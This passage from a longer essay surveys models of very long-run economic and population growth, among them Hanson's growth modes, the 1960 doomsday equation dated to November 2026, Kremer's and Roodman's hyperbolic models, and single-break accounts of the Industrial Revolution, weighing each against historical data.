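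That is possible because how gradual a transition is depends on how fast the new mode grows. The same power that spreads industry's arrival over 430 years would spread the next transition over about three years. After that, output would double more than 22 times a year, so it would grow several million-fold each year. The model includes nothing that could show whether factories and energy supplies could physically expand that fast.

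### Two or three past transitions

The forecast rests on very few cases. The human economy has changed modes only twice, and the third case comes from comparing an economy with the size of animal brains. In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz responds to Erdil's post by objecting that calling two events "phase shifts" makes them sound like products of a law, when nothing shows that there will be a third or that it would follow a simple formula. Erdil replies that nobody can assume the present growth rate will continue either, and that any forecast of future transitions needs some model. His reply is a good reason to take the possibility of another jump seriously, but it does not justify a figure like 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, because two or three samples give little evidence of how widely the next one could vary.

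In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) raised a different objection, to projecting a pattern forward without knowing what caused it. Without knowing why the earlier transitions resembled each other, nobody can say whether the same causes still operate. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, did not dispute the idea of a sharp acceleration, and expected machine intelligence to speed up progress enormously. He asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series failed to continue. A reply in the comments, apparently from Hanson, put the chance that it would fail at between a quarter and a half.

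In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess, though he sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern in their timing or speed.

Hanson has looked for more evidence in prehistory. Some archaeologists had proposed a revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago, which would be a step that his model lacks. In *Testing My Growth Model* he cites findings that point to slower change, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with features of much later villages. He says his model predicts a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 to about 5,000 years ago. But this is hard to reconcile with his paper on the model, where a power of 2.4 puts nearly all of the farming transition within a few thousand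 years.

Hanson has hedged fairly consistently. In the March 2000 draft, he called the data questionable and the model "vastly oversimplified". In April, announcing a revision on the same mailing list, he described the result as "a fantastic and radical prediction", perhaps worth further study. In the abstract of the final version, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. IEEE Spectrum printed the boldest wording, that he expected a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He wrote afterwards that this was a bit too bold, and that in his last draft he had said such a change "may" follow and would be "just as dramatic".

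Hanson also projects only one more transition, though nothing in the model rules out further ones. Suppose that every mode lasts nine doublings and grows 150 times as fast as the one before. At 2.3 weeks per doubling, the next mode would last about five months, the one after that less than a day, and the third about nine minutes. All the later modes together would fit into a few seconds, and output would become infinite. Roodman points out that extending Hanson's reasoning to a series of revolutions in this way leads to a singularity, so a model built entirely from exponentials produces faster-than-exponential growth over the long run. Foresight Institute chose to make each speed-up smaller than the last partly to avoid this result. Hanson considers an infinite series unreasonable and expects physical limits to end the acceleration. Even if the next mode doubled output only every two years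 and lasted twenty doublings, it would be over in forty years, and he thought the economy would very likely reach those limits within a few decades at most.

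## The view that growth sped up smoothly with the size of humanity

Growth can accelerate without separate modes. If more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people, the growth rate rises steadily as the population grows. On this view, farming and industry are parts of a single curve, and one feedback loop explains the whole acceleration. In its simplest mathematical form, the curve is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The best-known estimate of that date is Friday, 13 November 2026.

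### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the standard equation for a growing population, in which a population of *N* gains *a·N* members a year. If *a* is constant, growth is exponential. For fruit flies in a milk bottle, *a* falls as the bottle gets crowded, and their numbers level off. The three, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, suggested that humans might be different because they communicate. People can form coalitions against natural hazards, and a larger coalition might do better. So they let *a* rise with population, as *a*₀·*N*^(1/*k*), which gives

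d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀·*N*^(1+1/*k*).

This is hyperbolic growth with *B* equal to 1/*k*. Its solution is

*N* = *K*/(*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*,

where *t*₀ is the date on which population becomes infinite. They called that date doomsday.

To find the three constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. The best fit was

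*N* = 179 billion/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

with a typical error of about 7%. Because the exponent is so close to 1, world population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half of the time remaining. The margin on the date was 5.5 years either way. The fraction 0.87 puts it in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* points out.

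The date was partly a joke, but the paper's proposal was serious. The three argued that because technology had kept people fed for a hundred generations, our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. To prevent this, they wanted a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would cut births to about half the 1960 rate.

They also defended extrapolating so far. They calculated that, using the equation and the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date of doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The equation also gives a population of about 200,000 a million years ago, not far from Deevey's estimate of 125,000.

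### Population and the equation since 1960

The table compares the equation with population estimates. The estimates up to 1990 are the ones Kremer used, those for 2000 and 2019 are from Roodman's series, and the 2026 figure is from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

| Year | Equation (billions) | Estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
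| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 6.89 | 6.08 |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.62 |
| 2026 (January) | 205 | 8.3 |

For three decades the equation predicted too few people. The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says population began to fall behind the equation around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population still ahead in 1994. The equation gives 5.6 billion for 1994, almost exactly the actual population.

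Growth rates show the break much earlier than the population level does. In the 1960s population grew by 2.0% a year, faster than the equation's 1.6%. In the 1970s the two rates were nearly equal, at about 1.9%. In the 1980s the equation gave 2.4%, but population grew by only 1.8%. Growth had therefore fallen below the equation's rate by about 1980, but population was so far above the curve by then that it stayed above it for another decade or more.

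Strictly, the 5.5-year margin on the doomsday date extends to 2032. If doomsday were due then, however, the equation implies that population would be growing by about 18% a year now, but actual growth is about 1%.

Demographers objected from the start. They pointed out that population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to make a baby, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). Two years after the paper, Harold Dorn wrote in Science that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time. Yet for a time it was more accurate than the demographers' own forecasts. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall points out in a new Science essay that conventional projections kept underestimating population in the 1960s and 1970s.

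Birchenall's main criticism is that von Foerster mistook the conditions of one period for a permanent law. He writes that someone in 200 BC who extended the trend since the start of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. A rough calculation suggests an even bigger error, since a simple hyperbola drawn through McEvedy and Jones's estimates of 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 150 million in 200 BC reaches infinity around AD 70. Charlemagne's hypothetical forecast looks good only because the equation's constants came from data that ran to the 1950s.

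Birchenall ends with a joking doomsday date of his own. If the world's population shrank by 0.77% a year, as Japan's does because deaths exceed births, he says the last person would be gone by 5 May 3108. In fact, a steady 0.77% decline would leave about two million people alive on that date. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* reports that he is equally cautious about forecasts of artificial intelligence, where rapid progress may be real without leading to endless acceleration.

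Others reached similar verdicts as the day arrived. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) summarises an article in which the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse blames the way the model was built. The form of the equation guarantees an infinite population on some date, so the data could only determine which date.

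Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, views the equation more favorably. He told Tiroler Tageszeitung that it fits extraordinarily well from 1600 to the middle of the twentieth century, and that this may reflect a real feedback in which larger populations produce more knowledge and knowledge helps more people survive. Von Foerster and his colleagues had only hinted at this feedback when they discussed coalitions.

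### Kremer's model

Kremer gave the feedback an economic basis. He began with output *Y*, which depends on technology *A*, population *p* and land *T*:

*Y* = *A·p*^*α*·*T*^(1−*α*).

The power *α* is between 0 and 1. The amount of land is fixed, so we can set it to 1 and drop it. Dividing by population gives income per person:

*y* = *A·p*^(*α*−1).

The power *α* − 1 is negative, so income falls as population grows. Kremer then made the Malthusian assumption that population adjusts until income is back at subsistence, *ȳ*. Setting *y* equal to *ȳ* and solving for population gives

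*p* = (*A*/*ȳ*)^(1/(1−*α*)).

Technology therefore determines how many people can live, and

growth rate of *p* = (growth rate of *A*)/(1 − *α*).

If land's share of output, 1 − *α*, is one-third, then a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people.

The remaining step is to explain technology. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Economists call ideas nonrival, meaning that one farmer's use of a better plough design leaves the design free for every other farmer. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. If *g* stands for research productivity per person,

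growth rate of *A* = *g·p*.

Putting the last two equations together gives

growth rate of *p* = [*g*/(1 − *α*)]·*p*.

The growth rate of population is proportional to population. Starting from *p*₀, the solution is

*p*(*t*) = 1/(1/*p*₀ − *gt*/(1 − *α*)),

which is the doomsday equation with *k* equal to 1.

Kremer's model relates the world's population to the world's technology, because ideas cross borders. Belgium, for example, is small but uses technology from everywhere. The model therefore doesn't predict which country will be rich, which is Kremer's answer to the objection that China and India had enormous populations but were not the richest or most inventive countries of the twentieth century. He also considered whether poverty makes people less inventive. If land's share of output is one-third, extra people would slow technological progress only if a person's chance of inventing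 something rose faster than the cube of income.

A more serious objection came from the economist Charles Jones, who thought it arbitrary to assume that a given number of people always improves technology by the same percentage. Ideas may get harder to find. Kremer therefore used Jones's more general version, in which technology increases each year by

*g·p*^*ψ*·*A*^*φ*.

The power *ψ* measures how much extra people add to research, and *φ* measures how much existing technology helps or hinders further research. The growth rate of population is then proportional to *p* raised to the power *ψ* − (1 − *φ*)(1 − *α*). In the simple model both powers are 1. If *ψ* stays at 1 but *φ* falls to zero, so that each invention adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate is proportional to population raised to the power of two-thirds. Population growth then accelerates more slowly,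 but population still reaches infinity in a finite time.

The general version also allows a rival explanation, in which technology speeds up its own growth and population has no effect on it. To match the population record, *φ* would then have to be about 4. But with that value, a doubling of technology, such as the world had seen since the Second World War, would have made technology grow eight times as fast, and nothing like that happened. Kremer concluded that population must affect the growth of technology.

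### Testing the model on world population

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990, comparing the population at the start of each period with its average growth rate during the period. Each additional billion people was associated with 0.52 percentage points more growth a year. The fitted line also implies almost no growth in a world with almost no people, as the model requires. Population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The doomsday equation implies nearly the same slope, about 0.53 points per billion in 1960.

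The 92% comes largely from the fast-growing modern decades. When Kremer gave more weight to the longer, earlier periods, whose average growth rates are less noisy, the slope hardly changed (0.50), but population accounted for only 62% of the variation. He also estimated the power of population instead of fixing it at 1, and got values from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the weighting and whether he included the last two periods. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.82.

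Random errors in ancient population figures weaken the predicted link between larger populations and faster growth. If an estimate for the year 600 is too low, for example, growth over the next two centuries will look too fast, so a low population will be paired with high growth. Kremer found the link even though such errors would tend to hide it. Shared assumptions among the people who made the estimates could still create a pattern.

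The relationship does not depend entirely on the industrial period. By Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and by 0.073% a year between then and 1600. But the growth rate only doubled while the population became many times larger, so growth was not strictly proportional to population. The doomsday equation also fits the early estimates poorly. It gives 28 million people in 5000 BC, when McEvedy and Jones estimate 5 million, but only about half their figure for the year 1. Population grew much faster than the equation implies in the last few thousand years BC, and more slowly for the next thousand. In one of his tests Kremer found a possible break at 200 BC, and suggested that before then people were still settling new land and evolving biologically.

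### Regions cut off by the sea

World population provides only one history to test, so Kremer also compared regions that lost almost all contact with each other around 10,000 BC, when the last ice age ended and rising seas covered the land bridges between them. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have advanced faster.

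By about 1500, when Europeans renewed contact, the regions' technology ranked in the predicted order. The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked mainland tools such as the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, the inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24. Including Flinders Island makes it 1 in 120.

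Kremer also used the model to calculate each region's population density in 1500. He chose the strength of the population effect so that the model's figure for the Old World matched the actual one.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population c. 1500 | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
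| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model explains why Australia was hardly more crowded than Tasmania despite having over a hundred times the land. When growth is hyperbolic, a small starting population barely grows for a very long time. But the prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. Matching the Old World also requires a population effect more than six times as strong as the one in the regression on world data. Kremer suggests several reasons, including that the starting population may have been larger than the 4 million he assumed, and that contact across the Sahara was limited, though he had counted both sides as one Old World.

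The ranking is better evidence than the densities, but it has only five cases, and the regions differed in more than size. A larger landmass is likely to have more wild plants and animals that people can domesticate, and Ashraf and Galor show how much these mattered for early population. Land area could therefore have raised technology partly through better crops and livestock, not only through the number of inventors.

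### Why population left the curve

Ediev explains the break by arguing that the long acceleration came mostly from falling death rates, especially among children. Once most children survived, further falls in child mortality could add little to growth, and there is a limit to how many children people can have. The growth rate predicted by the doomsday equation passed 2.5% a year in 1987. That is De Long's figure for European settlers in the Americas, so even if everyone in the world had multiplied as fast as those settlers, population growth would have fallen below the predicted rate within thirty years of the equation's publication.

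Population growth began to slow well before reaching that limit, because families chose to have fewer children. It peaked at about 2.3% in 1963 according to IBTimes UK, or at 2.1% in 1968 according to Open Philanthropy. Women had four children each on average in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. The causes usually given are contraception, women's education and employment, and the move to cities. SciTechDaily puts today's birth rate at slightly less than half the 1960 level. Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted to achieve a cut of that size with their peoplo-stat.

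In Kremer's simple model, population adjusts instantly, so income per person never changes. In his more realistic version, population growth rises with income while people are poor, reaches a maximum, and then falls as they get richer.

Suppose technology improves just fast enough for population to grow 0.1% a year with no change in income. Families need only be slightly above subsistence to grow that fast. As population increases, technology improves faster, and population has to grow 0.5% and then 1% a year to keep up. Families grow at those rates only if they are better off, so income drifts upward. Eventually technology improves so fast that population can't keep up even at its maximum growth rate. Income per person then rises quickly, and population growth falls because richer families have fewer children.

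The sequence roughly matches what happened. Kremer's slope of 0.52 percentage points per billion people implied 2% growth at a population of 3.8 billion. The world reached that population in the early 1970s, and 2% was about the fastest that world population ever grew. In this version of the model, the acceleration itself causes the demographic transition, so the end of hyperbolic population growth is not evidence against the model. But Kremer built in the rise and fall of births because he had already seen it in the data, and the model would have failed without it.

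Growth after the transition depends on whether Jones's objection is right. If *φ* is 1, a constant population keeps improving technology at a constant rate. If *φ* is below 1, technology can grow steadily only while the population grows. With Kremer's illustrative values of 0.4 for *φ* and 1.2 for *ψ*, technology improves at twice the rate of population growth in the long run. When population stops growing, the growth rate of technology gradually falls to zero, unless a larger share of the population or something other than people does the research.

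That point may not be far off. The United Nations expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion by 2056 if present trends continue, according to APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) quotes their analysis as finding that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, the number of births needed to keep population steady in the long run. If so, fertility fell below replacement in the same year for which the doomsday equation predicted an infinite population.

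### Roodman's model of world output

Output kept growing after population stopped following the curve. Writing for Open Philanthropy, Roodman modelled world output, which he considered a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate than population was. He started in 10,000 BC because earlier figures rely even more on guesswork and he doubted that ideas could spread in the same way before people had language.

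In his model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power of about 0.55. Doubling the size of the economy therefore raises its growth rate by about 46%, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 3.5. In the doomsday equation the power is about 1, so doubling the population roughly doubles its growth rate.

Roodman also made growth partly random, using mathematics that financial economists had developed to price stock options. Earlier models treated events such as the Black Death as errors around a fixed curve, to which output then returned. In Roodman's model, a disaster shrinks the economy, and a smaller economy grows more slowly, so later growth is delayed. Good luck has the opposite effect. Twenty simulated histories all began with the world output of 10,000 BC. Output exploded before 3000 BC in one of them and had still not exploded by AD 5000 in others.

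He hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible rather than certain, but infinite output remained almost certain. Starting from 10,000 BC, the chance that output would never become infinite was 1 in 100 million, and the median date for it to do so was 1527. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

The narrow range reflects only uncertainty within the model, from bad luck and imprecise estimates of the model's constants. The model assumes that growth will keep responding to size as it did before, and Roodman's own tests give reasons to doubt that. The model underestimates growth in the nineteenth century and overestimates all four observations since 1990.

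The gap has since widened. Roodman's fitted curve, without the random element, reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and infinity in 2047. At a power of 0.55, such a curve passes through about $130 trillion in 2026, with output growing at nearly 9% a year. Actual output is about $91 trillion in the same dollars and growing at about 3%. A few slow years cannot refute a model that includes randomness, but they make 2047 look too early even under that model, in which a smaller economy should take longer to accelerate.

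The model fits the past well but makes the impossible prediction that output will become infinite. Roodman did not believe this would happen, and he offered two ways to understand the prediction. One is that the future may differ from the past. The slowdown of recent decades could be permanent, though he noted that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. World output grew more slowly in the first millennium AD than in the five thousand years before it, then sped up again.

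The other interpretation is that an infinite prediction shows where a model stops being accurate because it leaves out something that has become important. For example, the equations assume that new ideas spread around the world instantly. Real inventions take time to adopt, and any delay keeps output finite, although it could still become enormous. The equations also leave out natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of resources that economic activity uses up, simulated output surged, then collapsed once the resources ran out.

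He therefore treats the infinity as a sign that long-run growth is unstable. If the old pattern continues, he expects some kind of economic explosion, most plausibly through artificial intelligence, but he thinks a collapse is also possible. This claim is much weaker than predicting a date, and harder to test, because a boom, a crash or several more decades of steady growth would all fit it.

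## The view that the Industrial Revolution was a single break

Growth may have sped up only once. In this view, modern growth began with a particular change, such as the move from farms to factories, and then settled at a steady rate. A single speed-up is too little to establish a pattern, so the past gives no reason to expect another. According to Coefficient Giving, most papers on very long-run growth emphasise a structural change around the Industrial Revolution.

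The claim is mainly about income per person. Growth in world output also sped up when farming spread, so anyone who measures total output has to count at least two breaks. Supporters of a single break can answer that farming mostly produced more people with the same standard of living, as Ashraf and Galor's results suggest.

### The steady American record

Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and rises nearly twentyfold over the whole period. Economists often use the United States to represent the technological frontier, where a country cannot grow quickly just by copying others.

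During those 150 years Americans adopted electricity, modern chemicals, computers and the internet. A participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, says that the electrical, chemical and computer revolutions are almost impossible to spot on a chart of American growth. The best evidence for a single break is that each of these technologies changed much of the economy, but none permanently raised the growth rate.

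One possible reason is that ideas are getting harder to find. Coefficient Giving reports that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years, while income per person has kept growing at a constant rate. If each further 1% improvement takes more research than the last, electricity and computers may have kept growth at 2% when it would otherwise have slowed. A powerful new technology might likewise only keep growth at its current rate.

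Economists mostly expect the pattern to continue. In the most thorough survey that Davidson found for that report, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, and their mean forecast was 2.1%. But the organisers gave them growth figures only for 1900 to 2000, so the survey mostly records what people expect after looking at a century of steady growth.

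Growth was less steady outside the United States. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, describe British output per hour as growing at a steady rate after 1800, but the figures they print imply that the rate kept rising.

| Period | Growth in British output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1700–1780 | 0.03% |
| 1780–1820 | 0.9% |
| 1820–1870 | 1.2% |
| 1870–1913 | 1.2% |
| 1913–1960 | 1.7% |
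| 1960–1989 | 2.9% |

Some of the post-war growth came from catching up with the United States, and output per hour grows faster than income per person when working hours fall. Even so, the British record looks more like two centuries of acceleration than a jump to a fixed rate.

Growth in the world as a whole has not stayed steady for long either. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) puts growth in world income per person at 0.17% a year from 1750 to 1850, 0.88% from 1850 to 1950 and 2.2% from 1950 to 1990. Growth peaked at 3.1% in the 1960s and had fallen to 1.3% by the 1980s.

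Errors in price statistics may also hide variation in American growth. Hansen and Prescott cite William Nordhaus's finding that the price of lighting fell a thousand times more than conventional price indexes showed. If statisticians missed more of such price declines in some decades than in others, true American growth may have been less steady than the measured 2% rate.

### A switch from land to factories

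Hansen and Prescott built a model in which a single change produces modern growth. People can make the same good in two ways. Farms use capital *K*, labour *N* and land *L*, while factories use only capital and labour:

farm output = *A*·*K*^0.1·*N*^0.6·*L*^0.3

factory output = *B*·*K*^0.4·*N*^0.6

The productivity terms *A* and *B* improve at fixed rates, whatever anyone does. At first *B* is so low that a factory would lose money, so everyone farms. Better farming increases the population, as in any Malthusian economy, and wages and the return on capital stay constant. The cost of running a factory therefore stays the same while its productivity rises, so factories eventually become profitable. The transition requires no political or intellectual revolution, and Hansen and Prescott call it inevitable.

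Workers and capital then move to the factories. Extra people no longer have to share a fixed amount of land, so population growth stops cancelling out the gains from technology. In the simulation, the land-using method employs less than 1% of all labour and capital after three generations of 35 years. Output per worker eventually grows 2% a year, doubling every 35 years, and growth stays at that rate because the model contains no third technology.

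Some evidence fits this account. English real wages in 1264 were about the same as the average for 1750 to 1800, although technology had improved in the meantime. American farmland was worth 88% of a year's national output in 1870 and only 9% in 1990, as one would expect if land had stopped limiting production.

However, the model assumes the acceleration that it seems to explain. Hansen and Prescott set factory productivity to improve by 1.2% a year, to match growth since the Second World War, and farm productivity by 0.09%, to match population growth before 1800. The model shows why living standards rose only after factories became profitable, but not why factory technology improved thirteen times as fast as farming. If the 1.2% rate is extended into the past, factory technology became about 150,000 times more productive in the thousand years before anyone used it, which is hard to interpret.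 Hansen and Prescott also took the later fall in population growth from the historical record and did not try to explain it.

### Fewer children and more schooling

*Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) explains faster progress and falling births together. It starts from the economist Theodore Schultz's argument that when farming methods stay the same for generations, children learn all they need by watching their parents, and school adds little. When methods change quickly, the parents' knowledge goes out of date, and the ability to judge new methods becomes valuable. Parents in the model choose more schooling because technology is changing quickly, whereas in most earlier theories they chose it because they were rich.

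Schooling takes parents' time, either directly or through the work they do to pay for it. Once a family is comfortably above subsistence, the number of children per parent is

*n* = *γ*/(*τ* + *s*),

where *γ* is the share of time parents devote to children, *τ* is the share each child needs without schooling, and *s* is the extra share for schooling. For example, suppose parents devote 30% of their time to children and an unschooled child takes 15%. Each parent raises two children, and since every child in the model has only one parent, the population doubles each generation. If schooling takes another 15%, each parent raises one child and the population stops growing.

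Technology improves faster when the population is larger or better educated. While the population is small, progress is too slow to make schooling worthwhile. As the population slowly grows, progress speeds up, and once it passes a threshold, parents start to educate their children. Education speeds up progress further, which makes schooling more valuable. Births rise at first, because better technology lets families afford more children, and fall later, when the cost of schooling outweighs that effect.

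The sequence roughly matches European history. Western European output grew by 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1700 and 0.6% a year between 1700 and 1820, and population growth absorbed two-thirds of the increase in both periods. Average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in England and Wales in 1801–1805 to 5.2 years for those born in 1852–1856 and 9.1 years for those born in 1897–1906. Births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 a year in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century.

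Galor and Weil's model also offers a reason why growth might settle at a steady rate. Faster growth leads parents to have fewer children, and a smaller population then slows growth. Slower growth has the opposite effect. Coefficient Giving mentions this as one way the growth rate could stay constant without a coincidence in the numbers. But it is hard to reconcile with recent decades, when growth in rich countries has slowed and birth rates have stayed low.

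The model is only partly a single-break model, because it relies on population growth to bring the economy to the threshold. Kremer used the same feedback to explain a smooth acceleration.

### What population leaves unexplained

Jones tried to measure how much of the acceleration that feedback can explain. His 1999 simulation covers the period from 25,000 BC to the present and beyond, and new ideas appear each year according to

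new ideas = *δ*·(researchers)^(3/4)·(existing ideas)^(1/2).

The constant *δ* sets the general productivity of research. The power of 3/4 accounts for duplicated work, so doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of ideas by 68%. The number of researchers depends on the population and on the share of output that goes to researchers through patents, prizes or patrons. If researchers receive 5% of output, 5% of workers become researchers.

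Nobody has data on that share for ancient times. Jones assumed it was 5% in the twentieth century and, for each earlier period, calculated the share that would make the simulated population match the historical estimates. The table shows how much each influence multiplied the yearly flow of ideas, compared with the first period.

| Period | Rewards for invention | Population | Earlier discoveries | New ideas per year |
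|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000–10,000 BC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 27 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 39 |
| 1–1000 | 7 | 19 | 2.0 | 267 |
| 1500–1900 | 39 | 38 | 2.6 | 3,834 |
| 1900–2000 | 245 | 108 | 4.2 | 110,467 |

The flow of ideas rose about 110,000-fold. Population and earlier discoveries together account for a factor of about 450, and rewards account for the remaining factor of 245. An explanation based on population alone therefore leaves most of the increase unexplained. It works better for the period before 1900, when population and rewards contributed about equally. Between the last two rows of the table, the contribution of rewards rose more than sixfold and that of population less than threefold.

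Population growth could still have been enough to start an industrial revolution eventually. When Jones held the inventors' share at 0.5% of output, the simulation produced thousands of years of slow growth followed by a sharp rise, though the simulated population was too large along the way. When he kept the share at its nineteenth-century value of 0.4% instead of letting it rise to 5%, the Industrial Revolution came more than 300 years later. He concluded that some industrial revolution was inevitable in the model, but that its date depended on how well societies rewarded invention.

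These results support the view of a single break. A factor of 245 requires the inventors' share to rise about 1,500-fold. That cannot happen again, because the share would be only twenty times its present level even if everyone alive worked on new ideas. In the simulation, growth in income per person peaks around 2125 and then slowly falls towards zero.

However, the 245 is what remains after Jones accounts for the other two influences, and he used no direct evidence about property rights or patents to calculate it. Science, literacy or cheaper communication could have raised the same number by making researchers more productive. The split also depends on how much earlier discoveries help later research. If the power on existing ideas were 1 instead of 1/2, the factor for earlier discoveries would be about 18 and the factor for rewards only about 60. Jones rejected high values because they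 implied that inventors received as much as 5% of output around 5000 BC, which he found implausible.

Some of the fitted shares are implausible too. They are exactly zero from 500 BC to AD 600, from 1100 to 1500 and from 1600 to 1700, so the simulation has no inventions during the Roman Empire or in the centuries that produced Gutenberg's press and the telescope. World population grew slowly or fell in those periods, and the method attributes this to a lack of new ideas, adding war or disease only when that is not enough to explain it. Simulated population growth also peaks in 2025, about sixty years too late.

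### When English productivity began to grow

If the Industrial Revolution was a single break, that break should have a date. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) looked for it in English records from 1250 to 1870. They studied productivity, which is how much people can produce with given land, labour and equipment. Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity, because a plague can raise wages even if technology has not improved.

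If technology doesn't change, wages and population move in opposite directions along a single line, because land is fixed. Better technology shifts the whole line, so that the same number of workers earns more. In logarithms,

wage = constant + productivity − 0.70 × population.

The slope of 0.70 comes from comparing the change in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s with the fall in population from the Black Death. Given this slope, each later pair of wage and population figures gives an estimate of productivity.

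Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the English population, and real wages rose substantially. Then the population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. After that, population and wages began to rise together.

In the full version of the model, productivity growth was zero until 1590, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800 and about 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. A simpler version gives 19% per decade after 1810, but it leaves out the spread of steam power, which let coal replace energy that had come from land. Much of the faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution therefore came from land becoming less important, as in Hansen and Prescott's model.

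The starting date is uncertain. The simpler version gives 1600 as the most likely decade, but only a 60% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680. Productivity may also have grown before 1600. Kremer's population figures imply that it grew by about 0.4% per decade between 1200 and 1500, and the English data can't rule that out. A smooth curve would predict very slow growth of this kind.

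Productivity had probably been growing for decades before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament more power and made property more secure. This weakens a popular explanation, held by some historians, that these political changes started the growth. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest looking at earlier changes, including the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, the spread of printing and literacy, and the growth of overseas trade. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670.

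The English evidence supports a real but slow change after centuries of stagnation. Productivity growth rose around 1600 and again around 1810, and growth in British output per hour was still rising in the twentieth century. The rise in world growth between 1500 and 1900 is compatible with one slow step, as Coefficient Giving notes, but a step that takes three or four centuries is hard to distinguish from a smooth acceleration.

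### Naudé's hard steps

Naudé (2026) argues in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* that the Industrial Revolution was a rare event that also began humanity's final phase. He borrows a model the astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised to explain why intelligent life appeared so late in Earth's history. In this model, an outcome requires *k* unlikely steps, each of which would normally take much longer than the time available. The chance of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to *t*^*k*. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64, so success usually comes late if it comes at all.

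Naudé's six steps to industry are a large enough population, enough knowledge, the demographic transition, suitable institutions, a culture that applied science to technology, and cheap energy. He dates the last step to about 1700, the point from which world output best fits a statistical curve called a power law. He calculates that output has grown by an average of 1.84% a year since 1750, doubling every 38 years.

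He compares the result to cancer, in which a cell needs several mutations before it multiplies and eventually kills its host. To estimate how long humanity has left, he assumes that people alive today are typical of everyone who will ever live. About 117 billion people have been born so far, so there is an even chance that fewer than 117 billion are still to come. At 134 million births a year, that many births would take about 900 years. He expects waste heat from energy use to end growth in less than 400 years.

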